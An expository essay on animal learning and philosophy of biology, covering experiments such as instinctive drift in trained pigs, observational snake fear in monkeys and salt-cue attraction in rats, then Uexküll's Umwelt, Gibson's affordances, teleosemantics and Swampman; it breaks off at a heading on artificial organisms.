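Domjan counts fewer than a dozen papers that make the full comparison of two cues and two punishments, five of them from his own group. Still, the controls are good, and equipotentiality is false at least for rats. Rats inherit a bias about what a stimulus indicates, so they readily treat a taste as a sign of illness and a light as a sign of pain. They had no inborn dislike of saccharin or the light, and acquired one only because illness and pain were already bad for them. Skinner could put illness and pain on his list of evolved punishers and keep most of his theory.

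But he would need to say more about the kinds of badness involved. Miller later measured the rats' movements and found that the two punishments had produced different kinds of aversion. Rats that had learned to connect a noise with shock froze when they heard it, while those that had learned to connect saccharin with illness gaped, shook their heads and wiped their chins when it entered their mouths.

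### Animals that abandon their training

Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner, ran a business that trained animals for shows, shop displays and television commercials. By the time they published *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961), they had conditioned more than 6,000 animals from 38 species. Their methods usually worked, but some animals learned a task and then became steadily worse at it.

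One task required a pig to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five coins for each portion of food. At first the pig did this quickly. Over the following weeks it began to drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground with its snout and toss them in the air. Eventually the pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and no longer earned enough food in a day. This happened with pig after pig, and making them hungrier did not help.

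A raccoon learned to pick up one coin and put it in a metal box, though it was reluctant to let go. When the Brelands required it to deposit two coins for each reward, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. Chickens had to peck plastic capsules off a slide, and about a fifth of the birds began to drag the capsules into the cage and hammer them on the floor. The birds seldom did this until the capsules started to roll.

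Breland and Breland called this "instinctive drift". In the wild, pigs root for food, raccoons rub the shells off crayfish, and chickens break open seed pods. The trained animals drifted towards their species' ways of getting food, even though this delayed the food they were working for. The Brelands concluded that nobody can understand or control an animal's behaviour without knowing its instincts, evolutionary history and way of life. Marian Breland later recalled in CattleDog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms* that Skinner at first thought they were abandoning his approach.

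Skinner explained useless habits as superstition. If food happens to arrive while an animal is doing something, the animal may keep doing it. The Brelands allow that this might explain another of their cases, in which chickens only had to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds, but more than half began scratching at it. It explains the pigs poorly, because chance would not lead so many of them to the same habit, and the habit deprived them of food.

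A better reply appeals to Pavlovian conditioning. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found that rats will approach and nibble a metal lever that always appears just before sugar solution enters their mouths. Likewise, a pig might come to treat a coin as food if the coin regularly precedes food. This would explain why the trouble took weeks to develop, since the pig had to learn the connection first. But it would not explain why a pig roots at its coin and a raccoon rubs its coins together, a difference that depends on the species.

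The Brelands reported cases from their business and did not run controlled experiments. They say they picked the examples more or less at random from a great number of failures, but they do not say how often most of the failures occurred. The cases are also weak evidence about what the animals valued, because the pigs evidently still wanted food.

The pigs do show that rewards can fail to produce the behaviour that earns them. This is a problem for the claim that animals learn the right response from their surroundings, but not for the claim that the surroundings determine which response is right. Under the Brelands' rules, a hungry pig did best to carry its coins straight to the bank, so the pigs that rooted were making a mistake by the standard of what they themselves valued.

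### Monkeys that learn to fear snakes

An evolved system for avoiding snakes could include the fear itself or only a readiness to learn it. Susan Mineka and Michael Cook studied this question in laboratory-reared rhesus monkeys that had never seen a snake. Most showed no fear of snakes at first, but quickly became afraid after watching a wild-reared monkey react to a snake with terror.

In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) tested whether monkeys would learn to fear any object by watching other monkeys. They filmed monkeys reacting fearfully to a live snake and a large toy snake, then edited the tapes to replace the snake with either a smaller toy snake or artificial flowers. The fearful behaviour was therefore identical on both sets of tapes, and only its apparent cause differed.

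Twenty-two laboratory-reared monkeys watched either the snake tapes or the flower tapes in 12 sessions over three to four weeks. Before and after, the experimenters put the objects themselves in an open box with food behind them. They timed how long each monkey took to reach over the object, up to 60 seconds, and recorded signs of distress such as grimacing, shaking the cage or retreating to the back of it. Before the tapes, both groups reached quickly. Afterwards, the monkeys that had seen the snake tapes hesitated and showed distress at toy snakes, while those that had seen the flower tapes still reached over the flowers without trouble.

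A second experiment, with 20 other monkeys, used a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. Each tape now showed both toys. One group saw a monkey that was afraid of the crocodile and calm with the rabbit, and the other group saw the reverse. Only the first group learned to fear the crocodile, and neither group learned to fear the rabbit. If watching fear made monkeys nervous about anything like a reptile, both groups should have come to fear the crocodile.

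Monkeys learn to fear snakes more easily than flowers, and this advantage appears to be specific to fear. In an earlier study, Cook and Mineka used snakes and flowers as signals for a reward, and the monkeys learned about as quickly from either. This result counts against the theory that monkeys learn about snakes more easily in general because snake-like shapes attract more attention.

These monkeys had no primary aversion to toy snakes, since they reached over them happily before training. They do seem to have already had an aversion to the sight of another monkey's fear. In a later study, Mineka and Cook found that all the observers became distressed in the first session, even those that could not see what the other monkey feared. Only the observers that could see the snake remained fearful in later sessions, and one session was enough to produce a significant fear of snakes.

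Experience in the laboratory cannot easily explain the difference between snakes and flowers, because the monkeys had met neither and, unlike children, had heard no stories about snakes. The evidence that natural selection produced the bias is less direct. Cook and Mineka note that many venomous snakes live in India, where they say rhesus monkeys evolved, but they had little evidence that crocodiles had preyed on the monkeys. They suggest testing primates that evolved where there were no dangerous snakes. They also could not identify which feature the monkeys were responding to, though the toys had no smell and made no sudden movements, so sliminess and speed can't have been the cue.

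### A cue for salt

In the experiments on rats and monkeys described so far, the animals learned a new aversion from an unpleasant experience. Robinson and Berridge looked for a case in which a learned aversion would turn into attraction without the animal having any pleasant experience to learn from. They used salt because rats normally find very salty water disgusting but want it when their bodies are short of sodium. Laboratory rats almost never run short. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) note in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* that the rats' food contains plenty of salt, so an experimenter can make sodium deficiency a completely new state for them.

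Twelve rats learned that when one metal lever appeared, a tube was about to deliver a 9 per cent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into their mouths. A second lever meant sugar solution, and a third meant nothing. The rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that produce a strong appetite for salt by the next day.

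The experimenters then showed the rats the levers without giving them any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever and the meaningless lever did not change. None of the rats had yet tasted the strong salt solution while short of sodium, so they could not have learned to like its cue by enjoying the solution. Several days later, once their sodium levels had returned to normal, the salt lever attracted them much less.

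Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a model that combines what the rat has learned with its present condition. Leaving out a term for later events, the model is

V = r + log κ

V is the cue's current pull, r is the value the rat learned for it, and κ represents the current state of the brain's motivational circuits. In the state the rat was trained in, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so V equals the learned value. Suppose, purely for illustration, that r is −2 for the salt lever and that sodium deficiency raises κ to 20, whose natural logarithm is about 3. V then becomes about +1, and the rat approaches. The sugar lever became no more attractive, so κ must rise specifically for salt cues, and the rat must remember both that the salt lever goes with a salty taste and that it was unpleasant.

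The rats had learned that the lever indicates saltiness, but not that saltiness is good when the body lacks sodium, because they had never been deficient before. They had eaten mildly salty food all their lives and perhaps enjoyed it, which could explain some liking for salt, but not why they liked a cue to very strong salt only when they were deficient. Of the four sets of experiments, this one gives the clearest evidence of a built-in value, and the value depends on the animal's internal state.

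Some of what a salt-deprived rat does still depends on experience. Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with earlier experiments in which rats had learned that an action produced salt. When those rats became short of sodium, they did not go back to the action until they had tasted salt again and found it pleasant. Robinson and Berridge suggest that their own rats changed at once because they had a distinct object, the lever, that could itself become attractive.

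Salt may also be an unusual case. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, researchers recorded from rats' dopamine neurons, brain cells involved in motivation. The taste of salt lowered the cells' activity below its resting level in normal rats, but in sodium-deprived rats it produced larger peaks than sugar did. The researchers knew of no other food that switches between punishing and rewarding an animal according to its bodily needs. For most foods, hunger changes how much an animal wants them, a smaller effect than turning disgust into desire.

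### Selection by the environment

A defender of the environmental view can accept all these results by appealing to natural selection. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls an explanation "externalist" if it explains features of an organism by features of its environment, such as a polar bear's white coat by the snow it lives in. Theories of conditioning are externalist too, since they explain an animal's habits by what has happened around it. The second form of the environmental view applies the same kind of explanation to whatever the animal did not learn. On this view, selection favoured animals that solved the problems they faced in their environment, so their design reflects what that environment required.

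Rats' learning biases make sense on this view. Poisons enter the body through the mouth and usually have a taste, so an animal that linked its illness to a recent meal would be right more often than one that linked it to a flash of light. Robinson and Berridge note that sodium deficiency is rare in laboratories but common in the wild. They cite a report that elephants in Kenya follow the smell of volcanic smoke back to a mountain where they have chewed salty rocks.

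The externalist view also suggests when selection should build a value in and when it should leave the matter to learning. Cain describes an argument that learning takes time and can be dangerous, so that people may well have innate knowledge of things that were vital to survival and stayed constant throughout their evolution. The same reasoning applies to values. Suppose that a berry is poisonous in a proportion p of generations and safe in the rest. An animal with an inherited aversion always avoids the berry and loses a benefit b in the generations when it is safe. An animal that learns by tasting suffers a cost k when it is poisonous. The inherited aversion does better when

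(1 − p) × b < p × k

If b is 2 and k is 10, the inherited aversion is better whenever the berry is poisonous in more than one generation in six. If the poison is milder and k is only 2, the berry has to be poisonous in more than half of generations. By this reasoning, built-in aversions should be most common for dangers that were both severe and persistent.

But b and k depend on what the animal can digest and what else it eats, as well as on the berry, so we cannot determine them from the environment without specifying the organism.

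The same difficulty arises with the person and the dung fly on a shared pasture. An externalist can reply that they face different environments in the relevant sense, because dung is a nursery in the fly's environment and a source of disease in the person's. This reply is true, but it relies on the bodies and ways of life of the two species to decide which parts of the pasture belong to each one's environment. Some organisms also alter their surroundings, which makes it harder still to treat the environment as a fixed problem they have to solve.

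Cosmides and Tooby agree with this second kind of externalist that selection by past environments produced evolved design, so none of these experiments can support one view over the other. They disagree mainly about which part of the causal history to emphasise. Cosmides and Tooby say that a rat wants salt because of how its brain works, and the externalist adds that its brain works this way because its ancestors sometimes ran short of sodium.

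Anyone who says that the environment settles the right response must specify whether they mean the past or the present environment. A pig's ancestors found food by rooting in the ground, and rooting still works well in a wood, but the pig that rooted on the Brelands' stage went hungry.

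## The view that meaning is a relation between organism and surroundings

Relational theorists start from the externalist's difficulty with the shared pasture. They hold that a thing has meaning only in relation to an organism with a certain body and way of life. They disagree about much else, including whether the relation exists when no animal notices it.

### The tick and the flower stem

In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), the biologist Jakob von Uexküll pictured each animal in a meadow inside a bubble that contains only the features it can sense. He called the world inside the bubble, together with what the animal does there, the animal's Umwelt, the German word for environment. Feiten notes in *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt* that other writers use the word in different and sometimes opposed ways.

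Uexküll's best-known example is the tick. After mating, the female climbs to the tip of a branch, guided by the light on her skin, and waits there, blind and deaf, for a mammal to pass. She lets go when she smells butyric acid, which mammals' skin glands give off. If she lands on hair, the touch makes her run about until she reaches a warm, bare patch of skin, where she bores in and drinks. If she lands on something cold, she climbs back up. A mammal's body has hundreds of effects on its surroundings, but only three of them act as signals to the tick, and only in this order.

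Uexküll analysed each step as a functional circle ("functional cycle" in the English translation). An animal perceives a feature of an object and responds by acting on the object. The action then removes or replaces the feature that prompted it. The tick's fall brings her into contact with hair, which ends her response to the smell, and the warmth of bare skin later ends her running about.

Jakob von Uexküll's 1940 essay *A Theory of Meaning* follows the stem of a meadow flower through the worlds of four organisms. A girl picks the flower for its colour, tearing the stem at its thinnest point, and wears it as an ornament. An ant feels the grooves in the stem's surface and follows them to its food. A spittlebug larva ("cicada larva" in the English translation) bores into the stem and makes a foam house from the sap. A cow tastes the stem and eats it. The grooves that guide the ant make no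 difference to the girl or the cow, and the stem's chemistry matters to the cow but not to the ant.

An object's meaning can also change for one individual. A paving stone supports a walker's foot until he picks it up and throws it at an angry dog, though its weight, shape and hardness stay the same. Uexküll also cites experiments in which a dog had learned to sit on a chair when it heard the word "chair". The dog would then look for another seat when it heard the word, including seats that a person could not use.

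Uexküll drew much broader conclusions from such cases. He denied that objects stay the same from one Umwelt to another, and he held that space and time could not exist without a living subject. The flower stem example does not support these conclusions. If the cow eats the stem, the ant loses its path, so both animals must be dealing with the same stem.

The tick shows another limit. In experiments, ticks bored through an artificial membrane and drank any liquid behind it that was at the right temperature. Warm water would therefore be the same as blood in the tick's Umwelt, but it would not nourish her or her eggs. Her Umwelt explains what warmth indicates to her and why she drinks, but not whether the drink does her any good, because that depends on facts she cannot detect.

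Uexküll rejected natural selection. He thought that animals and the things that matter to them fit together like the parts of a musical composition, according to a plan in nature. One of his examples is the pea weevil, whose larva bores a passage to the surface of a pea while the pea is still soft, so that the weevil can get out after it has hardened. He argued that the weevil's ancestors could not have learned this by trial and error, since every attempt to leave a hardened pea would fail. That is a good argument against inherited learning, but selection does not require learning. It requires only that some larvae bored early by chance, escaped, and passed on the tendency. A Darwinian can accept Uexküll's account of how the tick senses and acts, because that account does not depend on his plan of nature.

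### Affordances

The psychologist James Gibson, in *The Theory of Affordances*, coined the word "affordance" for what the surroundings offer an animal, for good or ill. A surface affords support if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough for the animal and rigid enough to bear its weight. A physicist could measure all four properties in standard units, but whether they amount to support depends on the animal. The surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a person. A surface at knee height affords sitting, so the right height is lower for a child than for an adult. Most people can grasp a five-inch cube in one hand but not a ten-inch one.

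Some psychologists before Gibson thought that an object's pull on a person comes from the person's needs. Kurt Lewin's German term for this pull entered English as "valence". Kurt Koffka held that a postbox has this pull on someone only when she has a letter to post. Gibson replied that the postbox always affords posting letters to anyone who writes them in a community with a postal system. The need to post a letter affects only whether a person pays attention to the postbox.

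An affordance therefore differs from a thing's value to an animal at a given moment. Eucalyptus leaves are still food for a koala that is full, so the affordance remains, although the payoff formula would then rank eating them lower.

Gibson rejected the private worlds that Uexküll described. In his view, all animals live in one environment, which existed before any animal did. A species' niche is a set of affordances, and there may be niches that no animal has yet occupied.

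Because affordances exist whether or not anyone perceives them, an animal can be wrong about them. People walk into glass doors and mistake poison ivy for ivy. In a study that Gibson describes, Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk extended a sturdy sheet of glass over a drop. Many crawling infants patted the glass but would not crawl onto it, although it would have held them.

Gibson also claimed that animals usually perceive affordances directly, without first sensing a neutral object and then adding a meaning to it. He considered the objection that light carries information about a fruit's colour and shape but not its taste. He answered that features that always occur together can act as a single cue, which an animal may pick up as easily as brightness. This is plausible for ripe berries, whose colour changes as their food value rises, but Gibson admitted that people often misjudge the food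 value of substances. His claim about affordances doesn't depend on his claim about perception, since a mushroom can afford poisoning even if nobody can tell by looking at it.

### Stairs measured in legs

Critics can object that the relational view only restates the truism that the organism and its surroundings both matter. Skinner accepted that hay reinforces a rabbit but not a cat, and Cosmides and Tooby accept that avoiding dung is useful only if the dung carries germs. If the relational view adds nothing to this, it is hardly a third position.

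William Warren's study of stair climbing, published in 1984, provides the best reply. Warren, in *Perceiving affordances*, varied the height of the riser, the vertical part of a step, in relation to people's leg length, and examined which stairs looked climbable to them. The boundary came at about 88 per cent of leg length. This figure comes from a short summary, OUHSC's *Climbability*, which mistakenly describes the judgement as one about sitting. Warren calculated leg length by subtracting a person's sitting height from their standing height. If L is leg length, the highest riser that looks climbable is

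R = 0.88 × L

Suppose one person has legs of 80 centimetres and another has legs of 95. At 88 per cent of leg length, the highest steps that should look climbable to them are about 70 and 84 centimetres. A 75-centimetre step should therefore look unclimbable to the shorter person and climbable to the taller one. Both limits are far above the height of ordinary stairs because they are based on what looks possible to climb, not what looks comfortable.

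This claim is more specific than the truism and could have been false. Leg length would also matter if the limit were, say, 40 centimetres plus 0.4 times leg length. For the two adults, this invented rule gives 72 and 78 centimetres, which are not very different from the heights Warren's ratio gives. For a child with 50-centimetre legs, it gives 60 centimetres, whereas the ratio gives 44. Of the two rules, only the ratio leaves the judgement unchanged when riser height and leg length both double.

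Warren could also predict the boundary from a biomechanical model of climbing, so people's judgements reflected what their bodies could do. He also measured the energy people used in climbing, and the riser height that required the least energy predicted the one they preferred by eye. This result comes closer to a stair's worth to the climber, since two stairs can both be climbable while one takes more effort.

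Warren and Suzanne Whang later found a similar pattern for doorways. According to OUHSC's *Passability*, people use a fixed ratio of an opening's width to their shoulder width to judge whether they can walk through without turning their bodies. The numbers in such studies are not always comparable, however. Franchak and Adolph (2014) complain that researchers use very different definitions of the point at which an action becomes impossible. For stairs, leg length is also not the only factor, and later researchers added other variables to Warren's account.

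The reply works best when organisms share a body plan and differ mainly in size. No single ratio captures the difference between a koala and a person, because their digestive systems handle eucalyptus differently. There is also no obvious scale on which a person and a dung fly differ only by degree. Relational theorists can still say that the value of dung depends on both the dung and the body, but they have no number to describe that relation, and the critics' objection remains mostly unanswered.

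The stair study also doesn't favour the relational view over its rivals in explaining where people's judgements come from. Natural selection may have produced a visual system that measures steps against the body, or people may have learned their limits from years of using their legs. Either history could make their judgements depend on the ratio between step and body size.

### Organisms that choose and change their surroundings

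The geneticist Richard Lewontin had a different version of the relational view. According to notes on one of his lectures, *Richard Lewontin—Genetic Determination and Adaptation* (2009), he argued that surroundings contain an infinity of possible niches, and that an organism's activities determine which features matter. He objected to the idea that organisms adapt to niches that already exist. He asked when living in water became the niche of the seal's ancestor. While that ancestor still lived wholly on land, swimming was not a problem it had to solve.

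An essay in The New York Review of Books similarly argues that an organism's environment has no boundary comparable to its skin. A biologist has to know what the organism does to determine which parts of its surroundings belong to its environment.

Organisms also alter the conditions they live in. In a lecture that The Varsity reported in *Darwin revisited* (2003), Lewontin noted that each person's metabolism creates a shell of warm, moist air several centimetres thick. Many parasites live in this shell, so people's bodies influence how the parasites evolve. *Moving away from misleading metaphors* reports that Lewontin compared evolution to crossing a trampoline, because organisms change the shape of the ground as they move. He was replying to the way biologists often picture evolution, as a climb across a landscape in which height stands for fitness. Dung flies may alter their own conditions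 on a small scale. As more of them lay in the same pat, more larvae share it, and it becomes a worse place for the next female's eggs.

Unlike Uexküll, Lewontin did not reject Darwin. In *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, Levins and Lewontin credit Darwin with a radical break from earlier theories of historical change. Lewontin objected to the idea that selection solves problems set in advance by the environment.

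This conflicts with Gibson's suggestion that there are unoccupied niches, though perhaps less than it seems to. Before any seal existed, it was already true that an animal with the right body could live on fish in cold water, and Gibson's suggestion requires only that. Lewontin could agree and add that countless similar statements were also true, most of them about animals that never evolved. A biologist could not work out from those statements which problems the seal's ancestors would face.

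His argument therefore shows that problems exist only where there is an organism to have them, but not that organisms are free to choose their problems. Once the seal's ancestors hunted in the sea, the resistance of water favoured some body shapes over others, and the seals could not choose which. Every seal pup is born into cold that already existed and a way of life that its ancestors' habits helped to establish.

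The book *Evolution's Eye* develops Lewontin's idea into another answer to the charge of truism. It contrasts ordinary interaction, in which a separately defined organism meets a separately defined environment, with "constructivist interaction", in which each helps to define what is relevant in the other and can change it. A person on a staircase interacts with it in the ordinary sense, because a researcher can measure the leg and the riser separately and neither alters the other. A seal lineage that moves into the water is an example of constructivist interaction. The constructivist claim is more than a truism because it predicts that as organisms alter their surroundings, the same body or behaviour should become more or less valuable to their descendants. The size of this effect has to be settled case by case.

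### Sugar and metabolism

The biologist Francisco Varela and the philosopher Evan Thompson give the example of a bacterium swimming towards a higher concentration of sugar. The sugar would have the same chemical structure if there were no bacteria, but in their view it is food only in relation to a metabolism that can use it to keep the cell going. They call their approach enactive because they hold that a living thing enacts, or brings about, a world of significance through its own activity.

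Varela and Thompson locate meaning in the relation between a thing and the organism's continuing effort to maintain itself. This gives them a standard of appropriateness distinct from both fitness and the organism's own valuation. If a bacterium swam towards a molecule that resembled sugar but could not be digested, the molecule would attract it without being food. Hay does next to nothing for a mule's fitness, because mules are almost always sterile, but it keeps the mule alive. Their enactive standard therefore explains more easily than the fitness standard why hay is good for the mule.

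Reproduction is much harder for the enactive view to explain. Uexküll's tick drinks one large meal of blood, drops to the ground, lays her eggs and dies. Laying eggs does nothing to help a tick or a dung fly maintain itself, yet by the fitness standard it is among the most valuable things either animal does. A defender could say that the lineage maintains itself, rather than the individual, but this brings the enactive standard much closer to fitness.

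### What the relation leaves to evolved design

Tooby and colleagues hold that the world the senses detect contains no values, and that a learner must get its first values from its own make-up. Gibson seems to contradict them when he writes that physics may be value-free, but ecology is not. They disagree partly because they apply different standards for what counts as value. Gibson treats whether a substance nourishes or poisons an animal as a fact about the two of them, separate from whether the animal likes eating it. Tooby and colleagues are asking what makes the animal care about such facts.

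Gibson's theory does not explain why an infant stops at the edge of a cliff. She might see that the cliff affords falling and that falling affords injury, but without some aversion to injury or to edges, she would have no reason to stop. The enactive account of the bacterium has a related gap. Sugar would sustain the bacterium, but that alone does not make it swim toward the sugar. It needs sensors and a means of steering, and natural selection is the obvious explanation of how bacteria came to have them.

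Relational theorists are right that what a thing offers an animal depends on more than the animal's brain, and that it can change while the animal's evolved design stays the same. The design view leaves this out. The man who has the dung fly's tastes, for example, still risks infection. Gibson mentions a chimpanzee behind bars that uses a stick to pull in a banana beyond its reach. The stick changes what the chimpanzee can do about the banana within seconds, without any new selection.

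## Whether meaning requires an evolutionary history

Some philosophers think natural selection determines what an organism's inner states represent, as well as explaining how the organism came to have its senses. According to their theory, teleosemantics, an inner state represents whatever selection shaped it to track or to guide action towards. Two creatures with identical brains could therefore differ in what their brain states represent if only one had the evolutionary history the theory requires.

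### How a signal can be wrong

A simpler theory is that a brain state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that this theory can't account for any mistake in representation. Its example is someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. Because the paper caused the brain state, the theory implies that the state represents cats or crumpled paper, and so the person was not mistaken.

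Teleosemantics uses biological functions to explain how representations can be wrong. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is what helped earlier animals with hearts survive and reproduce. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has this function but fails to perform it. Similarly, a brain state whose function is to correspond to cats is in error when a piece of paper triggers it. This doesn't conflict with Hume's point that an "ought" cannot be derived from an "is", because teleosemanticists treat functions as facts about the past and do not claim that a heart has a duty to pump.

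Most of them also allow that functions can come from learning as well as natural selection, which matters for people's learned concepts and for artificial networks.

### The frog that snaps at small dark things

When something small and dark moves past a frog, a signal in its visual system makes it flick out its tongue. The signal could mean that there is a fly, that there is food, or only that there is something small, dark and moving. When the frog is mistaken depends on which reading is right. If an edible beetle and an inedible pellet, both small and dark, move past it and trigger the signal, the frog is mistaken about both on the first reading, only about the pellet on the second, and about neither on the third.

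| What the signal means | Frog snaps at the beetle | Frog snaps at the pellet |
|---|---|---|
| Fly | Mistaken | Mistaken |
| Food | Correct | Mistaken |
| Small dark moving thing | Correct | Correct |

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether a frog's prey means "fly", "small dark thing" or "food" to the frog. If the small dark things around ancestral frogs were always flies, then snapping at one was always snapping at the other, and both descriptions fit the frog's history equally well. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. For example, hearts always thump when they pump, but they were selected for pumping because only the pumping helped. This reply counts against "fly", since flies helped frogs by being nutritious and a beetle would have done just as well. It doesn't show whether the meaning is "small dark thing" or "food", because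 the look of the prey and its food value both contributed to the frog's success.

Ruth Millikan determines what a signal means by asking what its users, which she calls "consumers", needed. In the frog, these include the system that catches prey. That system helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where the tongue landed, so in her theory the signal means food. A signal can have this kind of meaning without being reliable. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive for cover. The splash can mean danger even if many splashes are false alarms, as long as enough past splashes warned of real danger.

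Karen Neander looks instead at what selection shaped the sensory system to respond to. A frog's visual system cannot detect nutrients, so selection cannot have favoured it for doing so. Selection favoured it for responding to a certain look, so the signal means something small, dark and moving. The visual system also responds to the light that the prey reflects, but Neander adds a condition that excludes the light, because the system responds to it as a means of responding to the prey and not the other way round.

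Millikan's choice makes meanings too rich. A fly did an ancestral frog no good if it carried a disease or if a crow was nearby, so critics say that by her reasoning the frog's signal should mean uninfected food with no crow nearby. Paul Pietroski raises a related objection with an invented species, the kimu. A mutation lets some kimu see red, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to look at red things. This keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. In Millikan's theory, the kimu's brain state means that there are fewer snorf this way, even though a kimu might not recognise a snorf in front of it and would happily join a crowd of them to look at a red flag. Millikan accepts this result. She argues that what an animal represents need not be what causes the representation, since otherwise a tortoise could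 never represent something as food.

Neander's choice has the opposite drawback, because it implies that a frog that fills its stomach with pellets has represented every one of them correctly. Her theory does allow for some errors, such as when frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. But the philosopher Fred Dretske describes a case in which a correct representation might even be fatal. Some ocean bacteria need low-oxygen conditions to live, and they contain tiny magnets that direct them down into mud with little oxygen. A person holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. For Millikan, the bacteria's magnets have then misrepresented where the oxygen is low. If Neander's approach applies to something so simple, the magnets have correctly followed the local magnetic field.

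Her theory also covers only sensory states. A different account has to explain thoughts about tomorrow, because tomorrow does not cause them.

No experiment on frogs could settle this dispute, because Millikan and Neander can agree on everything frogs do and how they evolved. Neander's reading suits a scientist who wants to know how the frog's brain picks out prey, and Millikan's suits one who wants to know why snapping at such things benefits the frog. In the terms used for dung, Neander separates what a stimulus indicates from what it is worth, while Millikan thinks its worth helps determine what the signal means. Neither meaning determines the best act. If most small dark moving things are food, snapping is the right response by the fitness standard even when a particular one is a pellet.

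### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that random collisions of particles had produced an exact duplicate of him. In a common version of the story, lightning strikes a swamp and the duplicate, Swampman, walks out of it. He talks as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so according to teleosemantics his parts have no functions and his brain states represent nothing. On this view, he has no beliefs about philosophy and doesn't see the swamp as a swamp. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of philosophers who want to explain the mind in scientific terms, which found that this problem was their main reason for not accepting teleosemantics.

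Part of the result is less odd than it sounds, since everybody can agree that Swampman doesn't remember Davidson's childhood, which was not his. The hard cases are the ones that need no past, such as seeing the tree in front of him.

Dretske replied that an appearance of design can mislead. He imagined a storm in a junkyard that accidentally assembles a copy of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle on its fuel gauge doesn't move with the amount of fuel. People would call the gauge broken, but nobody designed it to measure anything, so it hasn't failed to do anything. Dretske thought we should correct our intuitions about Swampman's thoughts in the same way. The argument is less convincing for a mind than for a car. If Swampman has the same conscious experiences as Davidson, it may seem to him that he sees something red, and a state in which something seems red looks like a representation.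 Dretske avoided this problem by denying that Swampman is conscious, which many people will find harder to believe than the theory he was defending.

Millikan and Neander both reply that intuitions are the wrong test. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical make-up would not be water, even if it seemed natural to call it that. Representation may likewise turn out to depend on history, and we should use the theory that best explains real animals to decide what to say about imaginary ones. One objection is that water's chemistry explains what it does, whereas history makes no difference to what Swampman can do now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that biologists do classify some things by their history. If they classified kidneys only by what they can do now, Swampman's would count as kidneys, but those of many people on dialysis would not.

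Nicholas Shea's theory only partly solves the problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains that Shea allows a system's inner states to acquire content once the system interacts with its surroundings and learns from feedback. Swampman would then start with no representations and gain some as he learned which of his actions worked.

By the fitness standard, dung still has the same value for Swampman as for Davidson, because they have the same gut and genes. Contact with it would be as risky for him in his first minute as for anyone else, and he would also recoil from it. But a strict teleosemanticist must say that his recoil does not yet involve representing dung as something to avoid.

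### Information that keeps a system going

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define meaning without reference to the past. They object that teleosemantics applies only to things that have undergone natural selection, so it is unclear how to apply it to the precursors of living cells or to organisms that engineers make from scratch. In their definition, a system's information about its surroundings is semantic only if the system depends on it to keep existing. This resembles the enactive view of the sugar-seeking bacterium, but it also includes a way to measure semantic information.

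The measurement relies on an imagined intervention. The researcher scrambles the correlations between a system and its environment, and then compares how well the system lasts with and without them:

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

V is the system's viability after a chosen length of time, and ΔV is the value of the information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure viability as the negative of the system's Shannon entropy, which is higher when the system stays within a narrower range of states. Swapping rocks between fields would not make them more likely to crumble within a year, so the information in a rock has almost no value. The same is true of hurricanes over an hour, provided that each one moves to another stretch of warm ocean with cool air above it. But if birds that have hidden food were moved to random parts of the forest, their memories would no longer match where the food is, and more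 of them would die.

A small invented example shows how to get from the value of the information to its amount, with the chance of surviving the winter standing in for viability. A bird remembers which of four equally likely trees holds its food, which takes 2 bits of information. It also remembers whether a distant pond is frozen, which is unrelated and takes 1 bit. A bird that finds its food survives with a probability of 0.9, and one that doesn't survives with a probability of 0.1. If everything is scrambled, the bird has time to search only one tree, and its chance of survival is

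0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3

The information is therefore worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Scrambling only the memory of the pond doesn't affect the bird's chances, but any scrambling of the memory of the tree lowers them. So 2 of the bird's 3 bits are semantic information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this proportion, here two-thirds, the system's semantic efficiency. The value of information can also be negative. A mutant bacterium that sensed food and swam away from it would do better if its sensing were scrambled.

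By this definition, Swampman would have semantic information as soon as seeing an alligator helped him avoid it. His apparent memory of where Davidson keeps his food is a less clear case. A correlation holds across many possible cases, and the researcher has to choose which ones to include. If they include lightning producing any brain in any swamp, the single match between Swampman's memory and the food's location is luck rather than a correlation.

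The definition deals less well with error. Kolchinsky and Wolpert identify the content of a system's state with the probabilities it gives for various states of the environment, after removing irrelevant correlations. A frog's signal might then mean an 80 per cent chance of food and a 20 per cent chance of a pellet. When a pellet turns up, the less likely possibility has occurred, but it's hard to say that the signal was false. Reproduction is also a problem, as it is for the enactive view, because the smell that leads a female dung fly to a place to lay her eggs would carry little semantic information for her.

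### Two artificial organisms with the same fitness

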